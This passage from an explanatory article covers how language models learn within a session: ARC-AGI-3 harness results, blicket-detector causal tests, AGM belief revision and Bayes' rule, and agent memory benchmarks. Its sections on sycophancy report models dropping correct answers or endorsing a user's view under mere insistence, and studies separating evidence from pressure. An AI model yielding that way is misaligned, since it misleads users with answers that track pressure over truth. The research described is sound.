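| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a strong result because the human median includes only people who completed the level.

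The weights are the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the model has available when it picks its next move. OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth.

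The adapter makes both changes at once, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributes. Keeping a good record of the game itself probably matters a great deal, though. In the bottom row of the table, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it supplies all the information needed to solve a game, and that a truly general AI should be able to decide what to write down. The harness also lets ARC Prize test every company's models under the same conditions. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their thoughts between key presses.

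By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, without specifying the harness. Smaller models remained far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scoring 2.82 percent. Evidently, a model needs both a context window and training that enables it to use that window well.

That training may have included many similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discusses this possibility for Claude Opus 5, whose score jumped to 30.2 percent in July, after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor and did worse than it on one game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke and that Opus 5 had still improved on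 Witness overall.

A model that had practiced on similar games would still have to discover the rules of each new game while playing it, so its later scores would still be meaningful. People who play a lot of puzzle games also get better at new ones. But such practice would make the scores a less reliable guide to learning outside puzzle games, and ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

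### How people and models discover the rules

A score shows little about how a player learned. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 successful human runs of the public games with 119 successful runs by models. The people were asked to talk continuously while they played. The models used harnesses that stored past screens or let them build a working program of the game.

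Both people and models used analogies and tested hypotheses. People were more willing to try things just to see what would happen, which made up 41 percent of their information-gathering actions and 11 percent of the models'. People also more often worked with a rough idea, such as that an enemy follows the player, without working out the exact timing. A model might instead record that an enemy's patrol repeats every eight moves. Half of the human runs included at least one rule described loosely, compared with 14 percent of the model runs.

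After first seeing a rule in action, the models usually understood it sooner than people did, taking 24 actions on average compared with 91. They also committed to many more wrong rules, 593 against 15, and corrected about three-quarters of them, a similar proportion to people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in the number of wrong rules is partly due to models writing their theories down while people leave many of theirs unsaid. The study also includes only successful runs, so it omits players who never recovered from a wrong idea. Still, the results show that models can drop a mistaken rule within a session when the game contradicts it.

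### Borrowing a test from preschool

Psychologists give young children a simpler test of discovery using a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an "or" rule any single blicket turns it on, and under an "and" rule it needs all the blickets together. Four-year-olds readily infer an "and" rule when the evidence supports it, while adults tend to assume "or" anyway.

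GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the test into a text game. With four objects and two possible rules, there are 2⁵ = 32 hypotheses, and a good experiment eliminates many of them. Each halving of the number of hypotheses gains one bit of information, so cutting 32 to 8 gains two bits. Models such as GPT-4o chose less informative experiments than a simple program that calculated the best one, and they did worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules.

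The researchers then gave the models the program's own test results, which left only one possible answer. All the models improved on "and" rules, but most still made mistakes, so they had been drawing poor conclusions as well as choosing poor tests. In a repeat of an earlier experiment with children and adults, most models preferred "or" even after seeing evidence for "and". They behaved like the adults, as one might expect of models trained on text that adults wrote.

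That bias was much smaller in GPT-5, the strongest model tested in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 identified both the rule and the right objects in 22 of 24 "and" games and all 24 "or" games. Among adults who chose their own tests, 34 of 51 succeeded with "and" and 48 of 51 with "or". One weaker model, deepseek-chat, succeeded in only one of 24 "and" games. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still trail the best human explorers on "and" rules, but they selected those people because they had made no mistakes. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and several more capable models have since succeeded it. The study did not include children, so comparing models with them directly still depends on the older experiments.

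A harder version changes the rule partway through. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan with four stages: test single objects, try combinations, evaluate the evidence and verify the answer. They also added a monitor, a second model that checked whether a rule had worked for a while and then stopped working. If so, the software told Claude that the rule appeared to have changed. The four-stage plan accounted for 94 percent of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor kept Claude from settling on the old rule too early. Neither reliably helped when the machine worked only some of the time or when the order of the objects mattered. Because the monitor's message is a hint, the experiment partly tests whether Claude can use one.

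### Exploring and being told

ARC-AGI-3 and the usual blicket games measure learning through exploration, in which the learner decides what to try next. When GX-Chen and colleagues supplied the test results, they measured only the ability to draw conclusions from evidence someone else had gathered.

People, at least, learn more from doing their own tests than from watching someone else's. Samiei and colleagues had a second group of adults watch other people's tests. With "and" rules, 45 percent of the observers identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of those who did the testing. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12 percent succeeded. Exploring seems to help mainly because learners get answers to the questions they have in mind at the time.

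Unlike O'Neill and colleagues' questions about Zorvathine, these tests don't measure learning from an explanation. An explanation makes learning easier in one respect, because it supplies the rule. But it can also contradict something the learner has good reason to believe. Training gives a model little basis for predicting what a purple square does in a game, but a great deal of information about how metals melt. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show whether a model will or should accept a user's correction.

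### When the context window runs out

The text a model learns from within a session takes up space in its context window. OpenAI reports that its models use about one token for each cell of a game's grid, so a screen takes about 4,100 tokens and a window of 175,000 tokens holds roughly 40 screens. People in Liu and colleagues' study needed about 950 actions on average to finish a game, and a full record of the screens would take nearly four million tokens, about four times the context window of Claude Fable 5.2. In a long game, the model therefore has to rely on summaries or notes.

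Models also don't use all parts of a long text equally well. In 2023 Nelson Liu and other researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. Newer models can handle much longer texts, but OpenAI still says that a fuller context window slightly hurts performance, so a user who explained Zorvathine a hundred pages ago may benefit from repeating the explanation.

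Even after a perfect run, GPT-6 Astra would have to rediscover the game's rules in a new session unless someone had saved its notes. A person who had finished the game would probably remember at least how to start. But a lesson that doesn't change the weights can't damage what the model already knows. If the user was wrong about Zorvathine, the model won't carry the mistake into later conversations.

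## What revising a belief requires, and how models respond to correction

The user's claim about Zorvathine conflicts with what a model has learned about other metals. If a model ignored every such claim, it could never learn anything surprising, but if it accepted them all, it would be easy to mislead. Philosophers and computer scientists proposed standards for revising beliefs long before chatbots existed, and researchers now test models against some of those standards.

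### Sentences that can't all be true

The dominant theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who proposed it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody has worked out all the consequences of what they believe, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they realize it.

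AGM has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. The usual definition of revision combines the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". The learner stops believing that p is false and then adds p. The resulting beliefs must include p, and they must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. The learner should also give up as little as possible, a requirement philosophers call minimal change.

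Suppose a learner believes that metals melt only when heated and that Zorvathine is a metal. It follows that Zorvathine doesn't melt when cooled, but a user says that it does. If the learner simply added this claim to its existing beliefs, they would contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the learner would be committed to believing everything. To accept the user's claim without contradiction, the learner has to give up either the law about metals or the belief that Zorvathine is a metal, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Giving up both would also restore consistency, but it would discard more than necessary.

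AGM settles such choices with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment. Beliefs that explain more and are more useful in inquiry rank higher, and the learner gives up the lowest-ranked ones first. Gärdenfors held that laws of nature should usually outrank single facts. By that standard, the learner should keep the law and conclude that Zorvathine isn't a metal, as a chemist might. But the same user reported the strange melting point and called Zorvathine a metal, and it would be odd to trust only one of those claims.

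A more modest change is to give up the law but keep a weaker one, that all metals except Zorvathine melt only when heated. The weaker law follows from the original, so it is already in K, and it is compatible with the new fact. A child might likewise store Zorvathine as an odd exception. Some philosophers prefer a version of the theory in which the learner's state is a belief base, which contains only beliefs held for their own sake. Beliefs that merely follow from these are lost when the beliefs supporting them are given up. If the base contained just the general law and the facts that Zorvathine and iron are metals, giving up the law would also mean giving up the belief that iron melts only when heated. The learner could keep that belief only with separate grounds for it.

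In standard AGM, the learner always accepts the new sentence. Philosophers have questioned this requirement more than any other for revision, and several theories drop it. In semi-revision, the learner accepts a conflicting sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with them. In selective revision, the learner may accept only part of a claim, for example that a sample of Zorvathine turned liquid in a freezer, but not that the pure metal always does. These theories are closer to what a sensible pupil does, but someone still has to decide which beliefs belong in the core and how much to trust a stranger.

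### Degrees of belief

Beliefs in AGM are all or nothing. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, deals with beliefs that a learner holds more or less strongly:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability the learner assigns to a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the probability the learner assigns to it afterwards. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, taking all the hypotheses into account.

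Consider a child with two theories about a balance beam. The child gives "only weight matters" a probability of 0.8 and "distance matters too" a probability of 0.2. An experimenter then hangs one weight far from the middle and two weights closer in on the other side, and the beam stays level. This would be surprising if only weight mattered, so the likelihood under that theory is 0.1, allowing for a sticky beam. Under the other theory it is 0.9. The calculation for "distance matters too" is:

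(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Another observation like it raises the probability to about 0.95. Each observation multiplies the odds on the distance theory by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4 and then to 81:4.

Evidence that is equally likely under both theories does not change the odds. So a user who repeats a claim three times, more angrily each time, adds little evidence, because people repeat themselves when they are wrong as well as when they are right. The order of the observations should not matter either, since multiplication gives the same result in any order. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning from a Bayesian point of view, reports that language models only partly meet this standard because they are sensitive to the order of examples.

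Bayes' rule also requires the learner to have the right hypothesis already. The child in the example can only divide probability between two theories. "Distance matters too" is vague, and seeing more level beams won't turn it into the rule that weight times distance must be equal on both sides. Someone has to think of that rule, but an explanation can pass it on to the child. The lack of one may be why the 5-year-olds in earlier studies cited by Larsen and colleagues did not learn the rule from awkward cases alone. Once the child has heard the new theory, it needs a starting probability, which has to be taken from the other theories. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to take, but if the new theory starts at zero, no evidence can raise it.

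The weight of evidence also depends on background beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an old puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. If the apple is the last unexamined object in the world, it settles the question. If billions of other objects remain unexamined, it counts for almost nothing. Two people can therefore see the same apple and rationally draw different conclusions. To judge whether a model responded sensibly to an explanation, a researcher needs to know what the model believed beforehand, but researchers rarely check this.

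### Remembering why

Two people who believe the same things for different reasons can also respond differently to the same correction, so a list of their beliefs isn't enough to predict how they will revise them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe has separate grounds for each belief, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy because he thinks she will vote however her party does. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

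Reasons also matter when a source turns out to be worthless. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers the book is a novel and drops both beliefs. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that she had a child. The reader should accept this without returning to the belief that she had both a son and a daughter. Standard AGM gets this case wrong because of a requirement called recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in removing it. Philosophers have argued about recovery more than any other part of the theory.

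In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed the truth maintenance system, a program that records which assumptions each conclusion depends on. When someone withdraws an assumption, the program finds the conclusions that relied on it and drops those with no other support. For example, it might record that "this flask will melt" depends on Zorvathine's melting point and on the temperature of liquid nitrogen. If the user then withdraws the melting point because they read about Zorvathine in a novel, the program drops the conclusion about the flask but still treats liquid nitrogen as very cold.

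A language model's weights don't record where each fact came from, because training adjusts the same numbers for millions of documents. Within a conversation, the text can partly serve as that record, because a model that wrote "the flask would melt because you said Zorvathine melts in the cold" can look back at that sentence. But the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, point out that a model can cite evidence for an answer even when something else helped to change it.

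### What counts as a model's belief

So far we have assumed that the learner has beliefs. Hase and colleagues consider three ways of thinking about a language model. It might be like an agent with a view of the world. It might simulate many agents, since it learned from text by authors who disagree with one another. It might also be like a database, which can hold conflicting entries without being irrational because its owner is responsible for keeping them consistent.

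A simulator would have no single belief about Zorvathine. It could continue a fantasy story in which the metal melts in the snow and then answer a chemistry exam on the assumption that no metal does. Fine-tuning rewards models for truthful and consistent answers, which makes them more like a single agent, but Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how much more. O'Neill and colleagues got 91 percent acceptable answers with the invented facts in the prompt, but this doesn't show whether the model accepted them, because a model that was playing along would also say that the flask melts.

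Even a model with beliefs could express its confidence in two ways. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, it might give "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80 percent as the next words, or it might be almost certain to write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Both could reflect the same degree of belief, but a researcher who looked only at the probability of the album title would conclude that the model was certain in the second case.

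Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, argued that suitably trained models can hold rational degrees of belief and revise them. They trained models on artificial text. The models' beliefs were inconsistent at first but gradually became coherent with further training on text the models had generated themselves. The result is encouraging, though text designed for logic experiments is far tidier than text on the internet.

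Most researchers avoid the philosophical question by treating the model's answer as its belief. This works well enough for measuring whether a correction changes the answer, but less well for finding out whether the model is convinced. That matters if the model later has to act on what it was told.

### An early test of revision

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 language models on Belief-R, which is adapted from experiments that the psychologist Ruth Byrne did with people in the 1980s. The model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. Then it gets another sentence. If that sentence is "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", most people start to doubt the conclusion, because the library might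 be closed. If the sentence is about having textbooks to read instead, they keep the conclusion, because textbooks are just another reason to study.

The test has 1,074 questions where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. Five people judged each example, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. The overall score averages accuracy on the two types of question. The best models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, scored only around 50 percent, though they did well on the original two-sentence problems. Many smaller models almost never withdrew a conclusion. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

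An average score of 50 percent is no better than a model would get by keeping its conclusion every time, since it would get all of one type right and all of the other type wrong.

But the test has a flaw too. Models must say what "necessarily" follows if the sentences are true, and by ordinary logic, it still follows that the woman studies late after the sentence about the library is added, because that sentence doesn't cancel the rule about essays. The expected answer depends on common sense about libraries, so a model could lose marks for taking the question literally. The models tested are also several generations old. Belief-R is most useful now for its design, which penalises a model that always revises its conclusion as much as one that never does.

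### Stubbornness and overreaction

Chatbot users complain both that chatbots stick to mistakes and that they back down as soon as someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in the same models. They asked questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of a town called Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model then received advice that supposedly came from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could vary both its answer and its stated accuracy.

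The researchers also hid the model's own first answer in half the trials, replacing it with "xx". This can't be done with people, because they remember what they just said. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85 and 39 percent.

In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and it always got this right. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed the displayed answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when they displayed its own answer, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

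Bayes' rule gives the right response to the adviser. Suppose the model is 80 percent sure of option b, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks a. The probability of b should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 percent, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have if the adviser disagreed, but only 1.1 times as far if the adviser agreed. Showing Gemma its answer raised its confidence, but even after the researchers accounted for that increase, Gemma gave opposing advice twice the proper weight.

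The oddest result is that Gemma, with its first answer hidden, often switched to the option given by an adviser who was right only half the time. It usually did so unless its confidence had been above about 77 percent. On a question with two options, such advice is no better than a coin toss. The model might have been treating disagreement as a hint that something was wrong, which is often a good guess in a real conversation, but the prompt explained that 50 percent was chance.

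GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see. A model's earlier answers are visible in an ordinary chat, so this bias should usually apply. Compaction could weaken it if the summary recorded the user's objection but left out the model's original answer. Kumaran (2026) later reported, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, that models' stated confidence is more closely related to whether they have committed to an answer than to whether it is right, so a user who asks "are you sure?" may learn little if the model says yes.

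### Teaching a model to update

The advice experiments involved a single piece of evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep learning as evidence accumulates. A model acted as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller and recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, length, number of stops and price. The traveller then revealed the right choice. After each of five rounds, the researchers measured how well the model could predict the traveller's choices among new flights.

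There were 624 possible travellers, each with different preferences. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that started by treating them all as equally likely and applied Bayes' rule after each choice. Most ordinary models learned almost nothing after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that they often defaulted to simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

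The researchers then fine-tuned copies of three small models. Some copies learned to imitate an assistant that always chose the right flight, and others learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. The table compares one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, with other learners. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Learner | Accuracy after one round (%) | After five rounds (%) |
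|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |

A program's guesses, including its mistakes, were better teaching material than the right answers. In the first round, nobody could have known the right answer from the evidence available, so training on that answer teaches a model to be certain too early. The program's guesses showed what a learner should conclude from the evidence so far. Qiu and colleagues had expected training on these guesses to teach the models to stay uncertain for longer.

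The skill carried over to other tasks. Fine-tuning Gemma only on flights raised its accuracy after five rounds from 37 to 66 percent on hotels and from 54 to 73 percent on shopping for real products. Fine-tuning changed the weights once, and the frozen model was then better at learning from each new customer, much as pretraining gives models practice at using what they read.

The shopping result is the more important one. The Bayesian program could succeed with flights because someone had listed all 624 hypotheses in advance. Nobody could list everything a shopper might want, so the researchers couldn't build a Bayesian program for shopping. The fine-tuned model worked without a list, but it chose among products on the basis of examples, and nobody explained anything to it. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that updates well on a customer's choices could also use a new theory.

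### When the user only insists

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer, or endorses a user's view, because the user pushes. One likely cause is training on people's ratings of answers, because people tend to like being agreed with. Sycophancy can look exactly like learning, since in both cases the user objects and the model changes its answer.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of models making audit decisions, notes that under auditing standards a challenge without evidence should not change an auditor's judgment, but a senior partner's review comment is a legitimate input. Human auditors don't quite follow these standards. They yield to a superior's instructions and, up to a point, to the client, but not to a colleague's advice. The study describes the evidence on models as divided. Research on sycophancy suggests they give in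 to anyone who challenges them, but recent benchmark results suggest the newest models may not give in at all.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from asking different questions. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 200 items with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a plain question. The user then argued for a particular answer three times, more directly each time. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model eventually endorsed the user's answer, excluding those where it did so from the start.

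| What the user argued for | Model agreed at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a well-established fact | 1.3 |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4 |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7 |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0 |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1 |
| A personal choice | 77.0 |

The easy and hard puzzle questions came in pairs that shared the same clues, so puzzle length doesn't explain the gap between them. Yang and colleagues used a program to find the smallest number of clues that rule out the user's answer. The more clues it took, the more often models gave in. The type of question mattered far more than the model, and how the user argued hardly mattered. Models gave in to plain repetition in 15 percent of conversations, and slightly less often to appeals to authority, popularity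 or emotion.

The researchers also tested whether each model could solve the puzzles without pressure from the user. Models gave in 3.5 percent of the time on hard puzzles they could usually solve and 35.5 percent of the time on hard puzzles they could rarely solve. Yang and colleagues call it a flip when a model gives up an answer it can reach, and deference when it follows the user on a problem it can't solve. Deference can be reasonable when the other person seems confident, although the user in these conversations was always wrong.

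Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, took the test again with reasoning set to maximum. Their rates of agreement on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 percent to zero. Checking a claim seems to be a good defence against a false one when the model has everything it needs for the check, as it did with the puzzles. It doesn't have what it needs to check a claim about the melting point of a new metal, which it can't work out by reasoning alone.

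These results show that recent models are hard to talk out of well-known facts. They don't show whether the models would correct a mistake, because the user's answers to the factual questions and puzzles were always wrong, so a model could get a perfect score on those questions by ignoring the user's answers.

### Telling a reason from a push

To separate revision from yielding, an experiment has to offer the model good reasons as well as pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares four conditions. In one, the model answers with no follow-up, and in another, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?". In the other two, the model gets real evidence, either as a reference note or as something the user thinks. The study counts how often pressure turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one.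 A good learner rarely gives in to pressure but often corrects itself when given evidence, whoever supplies it. The study found that training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at responding to evidence. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights.

Guo and Cui went further and varied evidence and pressure independently. In one of their 36 scenarios, which concerns whether a patient should receive antibiotics, the model might get a relevant medical fact, a demand from someone with a stake in the decision, both or neither. The fact and the demand always favour the same conclusion, so the researchers can measure the effect of each while holding the other constant. The control for the demand mentions the same person but favours neither conclusion, and the control for the fact still hints at the conclusion but adds no relevant information. Without these controls, a model might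 seem to respond to pressure when it was only responding to a longer prompt.

The model answered in three forms: a probability, a choice between supporting, opposing and being uncertain, and a recommended action. For choices and actions, the researchers compared answers with and without each message. The score is the share of comparisons in which the answer moved in the direction the message pushed, minus the share in which it moved the opposite way. On choices, Qwen3-8B scored 0.35 for evidence and 0.12 for pressure. On actions, it scored about zero for evidence and 0.18 for pressure. Evidence influenced its stated opinion about a patient more than pressure did, but pressure had more influence on the action it recommended for the same patient.

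Under pressure, Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities shifted about 9 points in the opposite direction to the user's demand. A test that measured only agreement with the user would count this as independence, even though the pressure still influenced the model. Llama was also inconsistent: when asked for a choice three times under identical conditions, it gave the same answer all three times in only 49 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for Qwen.

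Instructions can cause the same problem. When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B to resist pressure, its average movement towards the demand fell by 9 points, but the total amount of movement, in either direction, rose by 7 because some answers started moving the other way. Telling it both to resist pressure and to update on evidence worked better, increasing its response to evidence under pressure by about 23 points. The other two models seemed to improve as well, but 12 scenarios were too few to be sure. All three are small open models run without extended reasoning, so the design would carry over to the strongest current models, but the exact numbers may not.

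Some researchers now doubt that sycophancy is a separate fault. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, treats yielding and resisting as results of the same mechanism for updating beliefs. The study looks at how far the new opinion is from the model's own, who holds it, and whether the people pressing it all agree. Social psychologists have found that all three factors affect people. Children also take account of what an informant could have seen.

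*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) supports this idea with evidence from inside models. When a prompt contained both a user's belief and a conflicting claim from an apparently reliable source, models agreed with the source more often than with the user, so they were not simply deferring to the user. The researchers then removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell sharply and the models' other abilities were largely unharmed, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A model changed in this way might therefore ignore users who are right as well as users who are making things up.

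## Carrying lessons forward in notes and stored memory

A model that saves a user's correction as a note can use it in later conversations, but if the user was wrong, the model can repeat the mistake in those conversations. Developers rely on saved notes mainly for agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Notes let an agent build on its earlier work without new training. In several tests from mid-2026, notes helped agents surprisingly little. Newer models benefit more, though how much more depends heavily on the task.

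### How a lesson gets into a note and out again

Suppose a laboratory has a model plan its experiments. The model suggests melting a piece of Zorvathine in a furnace, the metal stays solid, and a chemist explains that it melts in the cold. The model saves the explanation in a note. For the note to help with a new task a month later, the laboratory's software has to find it and the model has to take it into account.

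The lesson can go wrong at any step. Without the chemist, the model might have concluded that the furnace was broken and saved that. It might save "don't put Zorvathine in a furnace", which is true but doesn't help someone choosing a flask for liquid nitrogen. If an older note lists Zorvathine among the ordinary metals, the model may leave both notes in the file and follow either one next time. Retrieval can also fail. The search program typically converts the new task and each note into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the notes whose lists are closest to the task's. A request for a liquid nitrogen flask may not be close enough to a note about a furnace to retrieve it. Even with the right note in its context window, a model may not act on it.

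The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to keep the full history in the context window. Nobody has to decide what to save, but the text takes more computation to process as it grows and eventually fills the window. Mem0, a retrieval system, extracts short memories while the model works and later supplies the few most relevant ones. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), proposed by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, maintains a playbook of advice that the model edits after each task. The model attempts the task in one call, reviews what went right and wrong in another, and adds or amends short entries in a third. The edits are small because a model that keeps rewriting a whole document tends to shorten it and drop useful details.

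What the model writes down matters too. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested agents on six sets of programming problems, using memories from other kinds of programming. On average, notes that stated a general insight helped more than the other types, such as records of what the agent had done.

But general advice can do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong job. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds in which the same families of task recurred. With the same stock of lessons, showing the agent only those from the relevant family raised its average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 pairs of runs with the tasks in random order, separate memories beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and beat one shared memory by 0.063, so agents with a shared memory did slightly worse than the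 agent that saved nothing new.

### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on sequences of related problems in six fields: fixing software, querying a database, estimating patients' survival, monitoring radio signals, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker. Each sequence has a hidden structure that an agent can discover while working through it but couldn't have learned in pretraining. Two or three experts in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

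In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores zero, so an agent that remembers how the database is organized scores higher. After question 20, the researchers rename some tables and change how others store their data, which makes some of what the agent has learned outdated.

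A strong model could score well here without learning anything, so the researchers also measured learning gain. They ran each system once with its memory intact and once with everything wiped before each problem. They then divided the difference by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 out of 40 on the database questions with memory and 8.2 without it. Memory thus added 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, a normalised gain of 44 percent. The table gives average gains over all six fields for some of the 12 systems, with 95 percent confidence intervals. "Notepad" means the model kept its own structured notes.

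| Model | Type of memory | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |

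Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, which is fair for ACE but too strong for Mem0. ACE cost more than three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much, while Mem0 gained just as much as the full history with the same model. The figures are slightly different on *Continual Learning Bench*, the leaderboard that the data company Snorkel AI maintains, where Mem0 leads the full history by 22.4 to 18.9 percent. The sequences are also short, at 12 to 120 problems, which suits keeping the full history because that method runs out of space on longer ones.

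Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad produced the biggest gain of any system in sales forecasting. In poker, Sonnet with the notepad won 115 big blinds (a standard unit of ten chips) over 120 hands, compared with about 317 with no memory and 340 with its full history. The poker opponents change partway through, from one who calls every bet to others who fold easily or bet aggressively, so perhaps the notes about one opponent became bad advice against the next. ACE had the highest score of any system in software repair but learned practically nothing about the radio signals.

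Asawa's tentative explanation, from a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), is that a model may be confident in what it has already written down and have more trouble revising it when new information arrives. Extra reasoning can also fill the context window with unrelated material.

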